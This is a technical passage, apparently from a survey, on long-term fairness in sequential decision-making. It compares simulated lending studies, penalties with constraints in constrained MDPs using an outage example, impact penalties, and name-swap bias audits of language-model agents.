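*Simulating Eutopia*, published in July 2026, challenges D'Amour and colleagues' finding that maximising profit is at least harmless. Its simulated lender serves 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose characteristics come from a well-known income dataset. The men start out wealthier, and any borrower who repays becomes wealthier. People apply more often if their group is wealthy and has had loans approved recently, so refusals discourage later applications.

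Palit and colleagues gave the lender a choice of six fairness terms. Half of them concern opportunity, meaning how often the lender approves people who would repay, and half concern outcomes, meaning wealth. Each kind comes in three versions, which reward the total across the two groups, reward the figure for the worse-off group, or penalise the gap. They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes and then ran it for 3,000 more, with ten repetitions. The results below are for a learning algorithm that takes the applicants' response into account:

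| What the lender's objective adds to profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Penalty on the gap in opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Reward for the worse-off group's opportunity | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| Reward for total opportunity | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |
| Penalty on the gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
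| Reward for the worse-off group's wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Reward for total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

Penalising the gap in opportunity made hardly any difference. The agent soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates, after which the penalty had no further effect and the agent went back to maximising profit. Although the lender treated applicants fairly, fewer and fewer women applied. Men applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. By the end, the lender was reaching only 1.8% of the women per episode.

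Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness has to concern outcomes, but their results support a narrower claim. Only the penalty on the wealth gap closed it reliably, and it reduced profit by about a third. The other two outcome rules ended with larger gaps than the lender that ignored fairness, because women's wealth grew seven to ten times as fast as men's. One of these was the rule favouring the worse-off group, which had worked well for the outages. The middle rows are also uncertain, since the gap of 208 has a standard deviation of 1,329 across the ten repetitions.

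The learning algorithm mattered as much as the objective. An ordinary algorithm, which did not account for how applicants responded to its decisions, ended up approving nearly everyone under five of the six fairness terms. This treated men and women identically, but left wealth gaps above 3,000 because the men had started ahead and applied more.

### When fairness pays for itself

Other work from 2026 is more optimistic about the cost of fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues, in a paper from November, ask whether a lender could end up better off by being fairer. Their lender chooses approval thresholds that minimise

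$$(1-w) \times \text{lender's loss} + w \times \text{unfairness}$$

where the fairness weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. It chooses using data on today's applicants, but then faces the applicants its decisions have produced.

They prove that if unfairness means the refusal rate of the worse-off group, some larger weight can be at least as good as a very small $w$ for both the lender and that group, and strictly better for one of them. This holds when accepting an applicant from that group at the lender's break-even point makes that person, on average, cheaper for the lender to deal with next time than refusing them would.

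The loan example shows how this can happen. Let the bands be 75 points apart, so that a repayment moves a borrower up one band and a default moves them down two. A loan to someone in the 70% band loses 2 units on average. But there is a 70% chance that they repay and move into the 80% band, where the next loan earns 2, and a 56% chance that they repay twice and reach the top band, where a third loan earns 6. If the lender refuses anyone who falls below the 80% band, the three rounds together are worth

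$$-2 + 0.7 \times 2 + 0.56 \times 6 = 2.76$$

A lender that looks only at the first loan would refuse.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the credit-score data. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. Every fairness weight below about 0.09 was a mistake in this sense when repaying added 37.5 points, below about 0.19 when it added 75, and below about 0.27 when it added 150. At weights of about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.27, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550, and the threshold for white applicants stayed the same.

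The gain depends on how the lender becomes fairer. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried penalising the difference between the groups' refusal rates, with repayments adding 75 points. As the weight on this penalty approached 0.4, the lender raised the threshold for white applicants from about 600 to 700. This levelling down removed the benefit, and the lender's later losses were lowest with no weight on fairness.

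They found a worse problem when they measured the lender's loss by the accuracy of its decisions. In an extreme case where scores could only fall, lending to more Black applicants produced more defaults, and the people who defaulted became less likely to repay in future. The lender could then correctly refuse them, so harming its applicants raised its accuracy, and anyone monitoring only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

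In their paper from May, Jabbari and Wang define the price of fairness as the largest share of utility that a decision-maker could lose by being fair. They count decisions as fair if the groups' mean scores afterwards differ by at most $\alpha$. Over a single step, the price can approach 100% as $\alpha$ approaches zero, even when the groups start almost identical. Over many steps, it can fall almost to zero if the decision-maker invests in everyone whose score it expects to rise.

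The main reason is that scores have a maximum. If selected people's scores tend to rise, nearly all of them eventually reach the maximum, whatever their group. The early losses are then small compared with the profits from a population of high-scoring customers. In a simulation of 1,000,000 people over 100 steps, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit.

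This result needs strong assumptions. One version of the theorem requires the chance of failure to be tiny for everyone the lender would select, and another requires the expected change to be positive at every score. Neither condition holds for group A, where a loan would lower the expected score of half the applicants. The result also depends heavily on the ceiling. Wealth has no ceiling, and in *Simulating Eutopia* men's lead in wealth continued to grow.

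### When fairness now agrees with fairness later

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, explain why treating similar people alike may or may not close a gap. They measure long-term fairness by how much each group's qualifications, such as credit scores, can be expected to rise over the whole course of decisions. They then divide the difference between the groups into three parts:

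- The direct effect is the difference in what the groups gain immediately from the loans themselves.
- The delayed effect arises because earlier loans have moved people into positions where they would do better or worse even without another loan.
- The spurious effect is the difference that would have appeared if the lender had refused everyone, which is in effect an inaction baseline.

They compare this with benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have an equal chance of getting one. The two agree about the direct effect if both groups have the same mix of people who would gain a lot and people who would gain little, and conflict otherwise.

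In the loan example, the lender with no fairness rule satisfies benefit fairness because it approves everyone in the top two bands and nobody else, regardless of group, and everyone in a band gains equally from a loan. The gap between the groups still grows by 32.25 points, because all of group B is in those bands and only 30% of group A is. All of that growth is a direct effect, since there is only one round and refused applicants don't change.

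Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022) proposed return parity in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*. It requires the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, to be nearly the same for each group. This is close to the long-run version of demographic parity that Wen and colleagues used, but each group has its own MDP. These MDPs share the same states and actions, but the groups can differ in where they start, how they respond to decisions and what they gain.

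Return parity is sometimes impossible. Suppose members of one group are permanently in a state worth 1 unit per step and members of the other are permanently in a state worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the groups' returns are 10 and 0 under any policy.

In other cases, Chi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference in returns:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\max|r_0 - r_1|}_{\text{rewards}} + \underbrace{R\,\delta(\pi_0,\pi_1)}_{\text{treatment}} + \underbrace{d(\mu_0,\mu_1)}_{\text{circumstances}}\Big)$$

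Here $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two groups' reward functions, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $\delta$ measures how differently the policy treats people in the same state, and $d$ measures how much the groups differ in the states they occupy over time. If both groups gain equally from the same treatment and the policy treats them alike, only the last term remains. Reducing the limit further requires bringing the groups' circumstances closer together, which equal treatment alone can't do if one group starts out behind.

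### When the lender can't see the gap

All of these measures are harder to use if the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, also from May 2026, shows that this can badly mislead an agent that tries to satisfy equality of opportunity. Suppose 100 people in each group would repay, and the lender approves 80 of them in one group and 40 in the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points. But if the lender checks only the people it approved, it finds that it approved 100% of those who would repay in both groups, so the gap it measures is always zero.

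In a simulated lending task with scores from 1 to 10, two algorithms designed for long-term fairness learned only from approved applicants and ended with true gaps of 0.37 and 0.30. An algorithm that ignored fairness ended with a gap of 0.38. When one of the fairness algorithms had access to everyone's true ability to repay, its gap fell from 0.37 to 0.05, but its reward fell by almost 30%.

The paper's method predicts the missing outcomes and encourages the lender to approve some uncertain applicants to learn about them. It reached a gap of 0.03 in the lending task. In a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to make the groups equally qualified, no method got the gap below 0.12, and the target was 0.05. Students' starting positions largely determined their later qualifications, so the agents' decisions had less influence.

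### How much depends on the assumptions

These models disagree about basic facts of lending:

| Model | Effect of a refusal | Effect of a default | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None | Lowers the score | Everyone |
| Jabbari and Wang | None | Lowers the score | Everyone |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, credit-score tests | Lowers the score in most tests | Lowers the score | Everyone |
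| Palit and colleagues | Discourages later applications | Leaves wealth unchanged | Mostly people in groups with more wealth and recent approvals |

Much of the disagreement over whether a lender can lend too freely probably comes from different assumptions about defaults. If a default does lasting damage, approving everyone can harm the group it is supposed to help. In *Simulating Eutopia*, a loan can make the borrower richer but never poorer, so the model can't show this kind of harm. A rule that rewards wealth would look less attractive if defaults left people in debt.

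Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal does not change the applicant's score, so wrongly refusing someone does no absolute harm and shows up only as a growing gap between the groups. They acknowledge that some settings would need a different assumption. If refusals lower scores, the case for lending to borderline applicants is stronger.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from proofs and simulations. *Simulating Eutopia* gives a good reason for this. Credit records usually come from a single approval rule, so they don't show how people would have responded to another, and a live experiment would require researchers to use rules they expect to harm people. *FairSense* (2025), also based on simulation, notes that such results are only as valid as their model of the environment. Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete test involved real users, but the stakes were much lower than in lending.

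I therefore trust the warnings more than the recommendations. One plausible model is enough to show that a fairness rule can do harm. But showing that a particular rule will help real borrowers requires knowing how they respond to loans and refusals, and the models are based on different guesses about that.

### What this offers the side-effect view

An impact penalty can count delayed harm only if the agent can predict it, and these models describe several ways that harm spreads. A default can lower a person's score and make the next refusal more likely. Refusals can also discourage a whole group from applying, and the agent then stops getting data about that group. A designer could include scores and application rates in the agent's state and use a model of this kind to forecast how they will change.

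The standard penalties would still measure something different. As with the lost wages the operator could have repaid, relative reachability treats a fall in a borrower's score as at least partly recoverable if the lender could rebuild the score with further loans, even if it never makes them. Liu and colleagues' $\Delta\mu_j$ measures the expected change under the policy the lender actually follows, which is what matters to the borrower.

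The two kinds of harm are also measured against different baselines. In the loan example, parity with 400 people in group B raises group A's mean score by 9.75, which is a gain compared with refusing everyone but a loss compared with maximising profit.

The long-term fairness models achieve this precision by using information that impact penalties were designed to do without. Most of them require someone to name the groups in advance. If group A contained a smaller group that was made worse off by every loan, group A's average could still rise and hide those losses. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues comes closest to avoiding this problem because it needs only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group.

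Studying how decisions change a group still requires choosing what to measure. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) points out that Liu and colleagues set out to study the well-being of disadvantaged groups and then equate it with a score. In their model, a family that goes without heating to keep up its repayments would count as better off.

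## Penalties compared with fairness constraints

Once a designer has chosen a measure of unfairness, an agent can treat it as a penalty or as a constraint. A penalty reduces the agent's reward for unfair outcomes, so the agent will still cause them whenever the gain on the task is larger than the penalty. A fairness constraint limits how much unfairness is allowed, and the agent earns as much reward as it can within that limit. Impact regularizers are penalties, while much of the research on fair sequential decisions uses constraints.

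### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second running total. Each step has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must not exceed a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

In the outage example, let $c$ be $+1$ for a cut to Riverside and $-1$ for a cut to Hilltop. With $d = 2$, Riverside can expect at most two more cuts than Hilltop over the summer. A second constraint with the signs reversed gives Hilltop the same protection. Both limits apply only to expected totals, so the single coin toss in June would satisfy them. A designer who wants the limit to hold in every summer has to require that separately.

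Constraints and penalties are connected by a number called a Lagrange multiplier. The constrained problem is equivalent to

$$\max_\pi \, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c\Big] - d\Big)$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing $\lambda$ lowers its score without bound, so it can't be the best policy. If a policy is below the limit, its lowest score is at $\lambda = 0$, where the constraint has no effect. When the limit restricts the agent, the multiplier $\lambda$ at the solution is the rate at which reward would rise if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. For a fixed $\lambda$, $\lambda d$ is a constant, and the rest of the score is the task reward minus a penalty.

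### When cutting Hilltop becomes more expensive

Suppose the operator makes $a$ cuts to Riverside and $10-a$ to Hilltop, and the penalty is the sum of squares. The operator minimises

$$(20 - a) + \lambda\big(a^2 + (10-a)^2\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = 5 + \frac{1}{4\lambda}$$

as long as this is no more than 10. At $\lambda = 0.25$, Riverside has six cuts and Hilltop four. A constraint that the gap be at most two gives the same result. A gap of two means a sum of squares of 52, and 0.25 is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that this sum be at most 52.

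Now suppose that a cut to Hilltop costs 3 units instead of 2. The operator's own cost becomes $30 - 2a$, and the best choice under the penalty is

$$a = 5 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ still at 0.25, Riverside has seven cuts. Under the constraint it still has six, because the multiplier has doubled to 0.5. A fixed penalty therefore allows more unfairness as the stakes rise.

Whether that is a fault depends on why the cost rose. If a contractor in Hilltop raised its prices, Riverside's residents have no reason to accept a seventh outage. But if Hilltop has opened a clinic that must move its patients whenever the power fails, a seventh outage in Riverside may be the better choice, and the constraint would prevent it.

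The operator can also adjust the penalty weight over time. Suppose it raises $\lambda$ after each summer by 0.01 for every unit by which the sum of squares exceeded the limit of 52. In the first summer at the new price, Riverside has seven cuts, the sum is 58 and $\lambda$ rises to 0.31. That is still too low, so Riverside has seven cuts again and $\lambda$ rises to 0.37. In the third summer Riverside has six cuts, which brings the sum within the limit after two summers above it.

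### The case for constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use constraints for any non-negotiable requirement, partly because there may be no penalty weight that gives the right answer. With the earlier unsquared penalty and a baseline of equal shares, for example, the best number of cuts to Riverside jumps from ten to five when $\lambda$ passes 0.5. At exactly 0.5 every split from five to ten ties, so no weight singles out six. Ramirez and colleagues give a worse case, in which the goal is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit. For any fixed weight, the penalised minimum is at one end of the range or the other, but the right answer is in between.

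Finding a good weight can also take many attempts. In one of their experiments, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. With an adaptive multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried met the target almost exactly, at 84% accuracy. The closest fixed weight that satisfied the constraint gave 74% accuracy. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. In their survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Reuel and Ma (2024) likewise note that a programmer who builds a fairness measure into the reward can't precisely control how fair the results will be.

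The accountability argument seems the strongest to me. A Riverside resident can check a promise that the gap will be at most two, but nobody can check $\lambda = 0.25$ in the same way. An operator who lowers it to 0.2 can call the change routine tuning.

Nashed and colleagues similarly argue that changing the reward in an MDP is the easiest and most popular way to alter an agent's behaviour but the least effective, because the designer can't tell in advance what the new optimal policy will be. To write a constraint, the designer has to state what the agent must or must not do, which makes assumptions explicit and gives people outside the field something to discuss. Constraints can also govern individual decisions, for instance by forbidding a power cut to any street where someone is on a ventilator. Nashed and colleagues add that choosing the right constraint is about as difficult as choosing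 a definition of fairness, and that few deployed systems use constraints, because they are complex.

Penalties are still useful in some cases. Ramirez and colleagues recommend them for preferences that have no natural threshold. A constraint also gives an agent no reason to do better than its limit. If cutting either neighbourhood cost the same, the squared penalty would lead an operator to split the cuts evenly, but an operator with only the constraint could just as well choose six and four.

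### When no policy satisfies the constraint

A fairness constraint can be impossible to meet. If the switch that disconnects Hilltop broke, the operator could protect the grid only by cutting Riverside, and no policy would keep the gap to two. An operator with a penalty would still make ten cuts to Riverside, whereas a planner with a constraint would report that it had no solution. That would be inconvenient during a heat wave, but it would alert someone that the switch needed repair.

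Wen and colleagues prove that some MDPs have no policy that satisfies demographic parity, and that the best fair policy may have to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. With nine heat waves instead of ten, for example, no fixed schedule can divide the cuts evenly, but the operator can make four cuts to each neighbourhood and toss a coin for the ninth. A fair policy always exists if what happens to a person depends only on the decision. For example, if fairness concerns who gets a loan, the lender can offer everyone the same chance of one, whatever their credit score.

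If the MDP is small and fully known, a computer can find the best fair policy exactly. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these shares, and so is each group's average outcome. Maximising one while keeping the others equal is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

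$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

which includes any randomisation it needs.

For larger problems, Wen and colleagues use a search that favours policies closer to satisfying the constraint and, among those that satisfy it, policies with higher reward. They tested it on simulated lending based on American credit scores, where a refusal could make an applicant less able to repay later. The constraint limited the gap in approval rates over time to at most 0.10.

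| Lender | Reward | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race and has no constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Has the constraint, but assumes its decisions don't change applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Has the constraint and plans for those changes | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Gives every applicant the same chance | 10.00 | 0 |

The third lender cut the gap by three quarters and lost only 0.3% of its reward. The second lender exceeded the limit even though its model predicted that it would not, which shows that a constraint's effectiveness depends on the model's accuracy. Wen and colleagues chose by hand the parameters that govern how applicants change, so the loss of reward may not be as small in real lending.

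All of these methods require the lender to know which group each person belongs to. Nashed and colleagues warn that designers usually leave protected attributes out of an MDP's state because the task doesn't need them, so they often can't use fairness as a constraint. The outage operator can compare neighbourhoods because it chooses between them. But to limit the gap between racial groups, or between people with and without medical equipment, it would need data on who lives where, whether it used a constraint or a penalty.

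### Fairness while the agent is learning

An agent that learns by trial and error can treat people unfairly while it is still learning. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues propose treating everyone identically at first, using the results to estimate how the world responds, and then switching to the best fair policy for that estimate. They prove that this keeps the agent within its fairness limit throughout with high probability, but the proof requires a very long first phase. For an MDP with ten states, two actions and ten steps, a fairness tolerance of 0.1, 95% confidence and at least 1% of the time spent on each combination of state and action, their formula requires more than 11 trillion episodes. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but even a tiny fraction of that number would be impractical for a lender.

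Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar obstacle using a different definition of fairness. They call an agent fair if, with high probability, it is never more likely to choose one action than another that would earn at least as much long-term reward. Until the agent knows which of two actions is better, it must choose between the two at random.

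The proof uses a chain of $n$ states with two actions. Moving right takes the agent one state along the chain, and moving left returns it to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. If the last state also gives 0.5, the two actions are equally good everywhere, so a fair agent must choose between them with equal probability at every step until it reaches the last state and learns its reward. With 20 states, it needs 19 moves to the right in a row, which takes more than a million steps on average. An agent without the fairness rule could get there in 19. The number of steps a fair agent needs grows exponentially with $n$.

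Letting the agent choose a worse action with slightly higher probability than a better one doesn't remove the problem, but it does help to let the agent favour an action whose long-term reward is only slightly lower. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for this weaker rule whose learning time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, which measures how far ahead the agent plans.

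This definition protects people from a decision-maker that favours a worse option, but not from an objective that itself disadvantages them. Cutting Riverside costs the operator less, so ten cuts to Riverside are fair under it. Tossing a coin each time is also fair. Strict alternation is not, because the operator would be certain to choose the more expensive cut in every second heat wave. Cimpean and colleagues make the related objection that, in fraud detection, a continent may have more fraudulent transactions, but that alone may not justify flagging more of its customers.

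Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, accept that an agent that learns as it acts can't be certain of satisfying a constraint from the start, so they limit its losses instead. Their algorithm adjusts a Lagrange multiplier after each episode. They prove that, with high probability, its total lost reward and its total fairness shortfall each grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks, but halving it takes four times as many episodes.

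The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin, and that rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features. Yin and colleagues expect these assumptions to fail often in practice, so they also tested a deep-learning version with no guarantee. In simulated populations, their methods could learn to give up short-term performance for a fairer state later, and to avoid the delayed harm that rules applied at each step can cause. Their measure adds up the shortfall over episodes, so an agent can offset an unfair start by later doing better than the limit requires, even if the people who benefit are not the ones it treated badly.

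### Penalties for past and expected gaps

Fair-PPO is a recent example of the penalty approach. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add a fairness term to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. For demographic parity, the penalty is $\lambda$ times

$$\alpha\,\big|\bar{G}_1 - \bar{G}_0\big| + \beta\,\big|\bar{V}_1 - \bar{V}_0\big|$$

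where $\bar{G}_j$ is the average total reward of group $j$ in the last episode and $\bar{V}_j$ is the average reward the group can expect from the current state onwards. The first part concerns past outcomes and the second concerns future ones.

The two parts can conflict. Suppose Riverside has had three of the first four cuts. If the operator gives Hilltop four of the remaining six, the totals are equal, but the expected gap from that point on is two. If it splits the remaining cuts evenly, the expected gap is zero, but Riverside ends the summer with two more cuts than Hilltop. With $\alpha = \beta$, and gaps counted in cuts, the penalty at that point is the same for both plans. Only the backward-looking part gives the operator a reason to make up for the earlier cuts.

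La Malfa and colleagues tested 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in two simulations. In one, agents grow and eat berries, and half of them can move only every second turn. Agents trained with the fairest versions of Fair-PPO spent much of their time ripening berries that others could eat. The other simulates a hospital with 300 patients a day, some of whom have impaired mobility and need an escort. Three agents assign the escorts, wards and doctors. FEN and SOTO are earlier algorithms for fair learning.

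| Method | Gap in patients' rewards | Patients treated per day |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 6.83 | 105.9 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.25$ | 6.98 | 105.7 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 6.62 | 105.8 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ | 5.31 | 68.7 |
| FEN | 11.76 | 223.2 |
| SOTO | 9.10 | 240.0 |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Fair-PPO finds the fairest policies but loses some efficiency. The loss is large, since the version with the smallest gap treated 35% fewer patients than PPO and 71% fewer than SOTO. It's hard to see why patients with impaired mobility would prefer that hospital. The weights also had erratic effects, and one combination produced a slightly larger gap than no penalty. A constraint requiring at least 200 treated patients a day would have ruled out every version of Fair-PPO in the table.

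### Choosing from several policies

People can't easily say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness. Cimpean and colleagues address this problem with FAReL, a framework that keeps the task reward and several fairness measures separate instead of combining them with a fixed weight. It learns a set of policies with different trade-offs and shows the results to stakeholders, who choose a policy. The model also records feedback on whether each decision was correct, where available.

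The operator could present six policies for the outages, giving Riverside between five and ten cuts. Each cut moved from Riverside to Hilltop would cost 1 unit and narrow the gap between them by two. If the cost of cutting Hilltop rose, the stakeholders could choose again using the new figures, whereas with a fixed penalty the split would change without anyone deciding that it should.

In simulated hiring and fraud detection, Cimpean and colleagues found fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance. The method requires less knowledge in advance than a fixed weight or limit, but the designer still has to name the groups and the fairness measures. It also doesn't determine who chooses from the list of policies, and the operator's shareholders and Riverside's residents would probably choose differently.

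### A limit on lost task performance

Side-effect research has its own constrained method, in which the limit applies to the task. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, let an agent give up a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack, to reduce side effects. If $V^*$ is the best possible task value and $V^\pi$ the value of policy $\pi$, the agent solves

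$$\min_\pi \; \text{side effects}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^* - V^\pi \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the slack. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give the method in full and explain how to find the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. The agent solves the task once normally and once with every harmful action disabled, then takes the difference. The robot on the six-square grid earned 8 by breaking the vase and 6 by going around it, so it needs a slack of 2.

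Every action available to the outage operator cuts somebody off, so disabling the harmful ones would leave it with nothing to do, and a person would have to choose the slack. Suppose they choose 4 and measure the harm by the sum of squares. The table shows how many of the ten cuts Riverside has under each approach as Hilltop becomes more expensive:

| Extra cost of each Hilltop cut | Gap of at most two | Penalty with $\lambda = 0.25$ | Slack of 4 |
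|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

As the cost rises, the slack method protects Riverside least, because it guarantees the operator's performance and leaves the residents to bear the uncertainty. The fairness constraint guarantees fair treatment instead, so the uncertainty falls on the operator, who in the last row would incur a cost 20 units above that of the lowest-cost policy. Slack is sensible for the undesirable but not dangerous harms that Saisubramanian and colleagues have in mind, such as a robot dirtying a rug, but it is harder to defend where people have a right to fair treatment.

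The method's advantage is that the agent can learn about harms its designer overlooked. In simulations of a robot pushing a box and a car driving through puddles, the agent learned from several kinds of feedback. It needed relatively few examples when a person stopped it and showed it an acceptable action. When the person objected only to severe harm, the agent never learned to avoid mild harm.

This kind of feedback would be less useful for the outages because the method deals with harms that appear immediately after an action, while the gap between the neighbourhoods builds up over a summer. Saisubramanian and colleagues also point out that people may struggle to judge actions in isolation. A reviewer asked to approve a single cut to Riverside would have no reason to object, even if there had already been nine others.

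### Harms that nobody listed

General impact penalties are the most promising protection against harms that nobody foresaw. Lindner and colleagues describe them as a coarse approximation of everything people care about in the environment but haven't specified, and Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method generates its side-effect penalty automatically. Suppose the operator finds a quicker way to disconnect Riverside that eventually burns out the transformer. A limit on the gap would allow this because the number of cuts stays the same. An impact penalty could discourage it even if no one had thought to forbid it, provided the state included the transformer's condition.

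| Approach | What it can guarantee | What the designer must supply | Harms nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraint | A limit on unfairness, if the model is right and some policy meets it | Groups, a measure and a limit | No protection |
| Fairness penalty | No particular level of fairness | Groups, a measure and a weight | No protection |
| Slack method | A limit on lost task performance | A slack and feedback about harm | Those that people notice and report |
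| General impact penalty | No particular level of harm | A baseline, a deviation measure and a weight | Those that change the state in ways the measure counts |

A designer could combine the first and last of these by limiting the gap to two and adding an impact penalty for everything else. This would deal with both the transformer and the ten cuts to Riverside, but the limit and the penalty can conflict. In the earlier example, where three outages make a neighbourhood permanently ill, the impact penalty alone led the operator to make all ten cuts in Riverside, at a total cost of 16. With the gap limited to two, the best policy is six cuts in one neighbourhood and four in the other, which makes both neighbourhoods ill and raises the total cost to 23.

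The designer could forbid lasting illness, but no policy would satisfy that constraint, because each neighbourhood can safely take only two outages and there are ten heat waves. Preventing lasting illness would require more generating capacity or somewhere else to cut power, and the operator's model includes neither.

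## How unfair effects are detected

Penalties and constraints can only limit unfairness that somebody has measured. In the outage example, the cuts are easy to count. Agents built on language models are harder to check, because they receive their objectives in ordinary language and can affect people the designer never considered. Researchers have tested these agents for side effects and for discrimination, but the two kinds of test use different comparisons.

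### Removing the agent or changing the person

Researchers detect side effects by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent, or with another baseline described earlier. Auditors detect discrimination by giving the same agent two cases that differ in only one attribute, such as the name on a job application, and checking whether it treats them differently.

An agent can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose everyone in Riverside belongs to group A and everyone in Hilltop to group B. Compared with a summer without cuts, the cheapest policy causes ten outages for group A and none for group B, so a side-effect test that counts outages by neighbourhood shows a large gap. But if an auditor swaps the residents' names in the operator's records and leaves the costs unchanged, the operator still cuts Riverside every time and passes the audit.

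Suppose a lender approves one applicant and refuses another whose application is identical except for the name. The lender fails a fairness audit, but a test for harmful side effects detects nothing, because neither applicant would have had a loan without the lender, so neither is worse off.

Swapping names is also narrower than testing for counterfactual fairness, which accounts for everything the attribute has influenced. If past discrimination left Riverside with lines that are cheap to cut, the operator could be counterfactually unfair and still pass the audit.

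*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) sorts causal definitions of fairness into two families. The first is based on hypothetically changing a person's protected attribute, and the second on hypothetically changing the decision and comparing the results across groups. An example of the second kind is counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that, among rejected college applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same for each race. A college violates it if 40 of 100 rejected applicants in one group would have graduated but only 20 of 100 in another. Fairness research therefore already compares outcomes with and without a decision, but these definitions apply the comparison to a single decision, not to everything an agent does.

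Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that enforcing a definition from either family almost always rules out some policy that everyone who values both graduation and diversity would prefer. That seems a good reason to use these comparisons to look for problems without requiring every policy to satisfy them exactly.

### Audits that change only the name

Auditors usually change the race that the decision-maker perceives, because it is hard to say what changing someone's race would mean. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage and gave each profile six names, which signalled a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models, three from Anthropic and one from Meta. Each model made a yes-or-no decision and gave a score, such as a candidate's quality from 0 to 100.

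A model can score the same profile differently between runs, so some differences between names are only noise. An earlier draft of the paper compared the spread of scores across six names with the difference between two runs on the same profile. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which the researchers read as substantial bias. They later realised the comparison was faulty, because six scores are usually more spread out than two.

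A model that decides by tossing a fair coin shows the problem. Two runs on the same profile disagree half the time. But the six versions of a profile all get the same decision only if all six tosses match, so they disagree with probability

$$1 - 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.97$$

The coin's results seem to vary nearly twice as much with names as by chance. If the noise in scores is normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is 2.53 standard deviations and the expected difference between two is 1.13, so the ratio is about 2.25 even without bias. This effect accounts for almost all of the earlier finding.

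Morla and colleagues now compare the spread across six names with the spread that noise alone would produce across six runs. Correcting the earlier, faulty comparison reduced the number of combinations of model, task and prompt above the noise level from 32 of 40 to 10. In most of those 10, the model repeated itself so exactly that the researchers couldn't estimate the noise reliably.

Shuffling the group labels within each set of six shows how often chance would produce differences between group averages as large as the real ones. This test can detect a small bias that recurs across profiles. In the main analysis, 4 of 34 combinations showed such a bias, all in hiring. In those four, the standard deviation of the group effects was only 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise, and the highest and lowest group averages were 1.44 to 2.67 points apart on the 100-point scale. White-male-coded names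 had the lowest average in all four.

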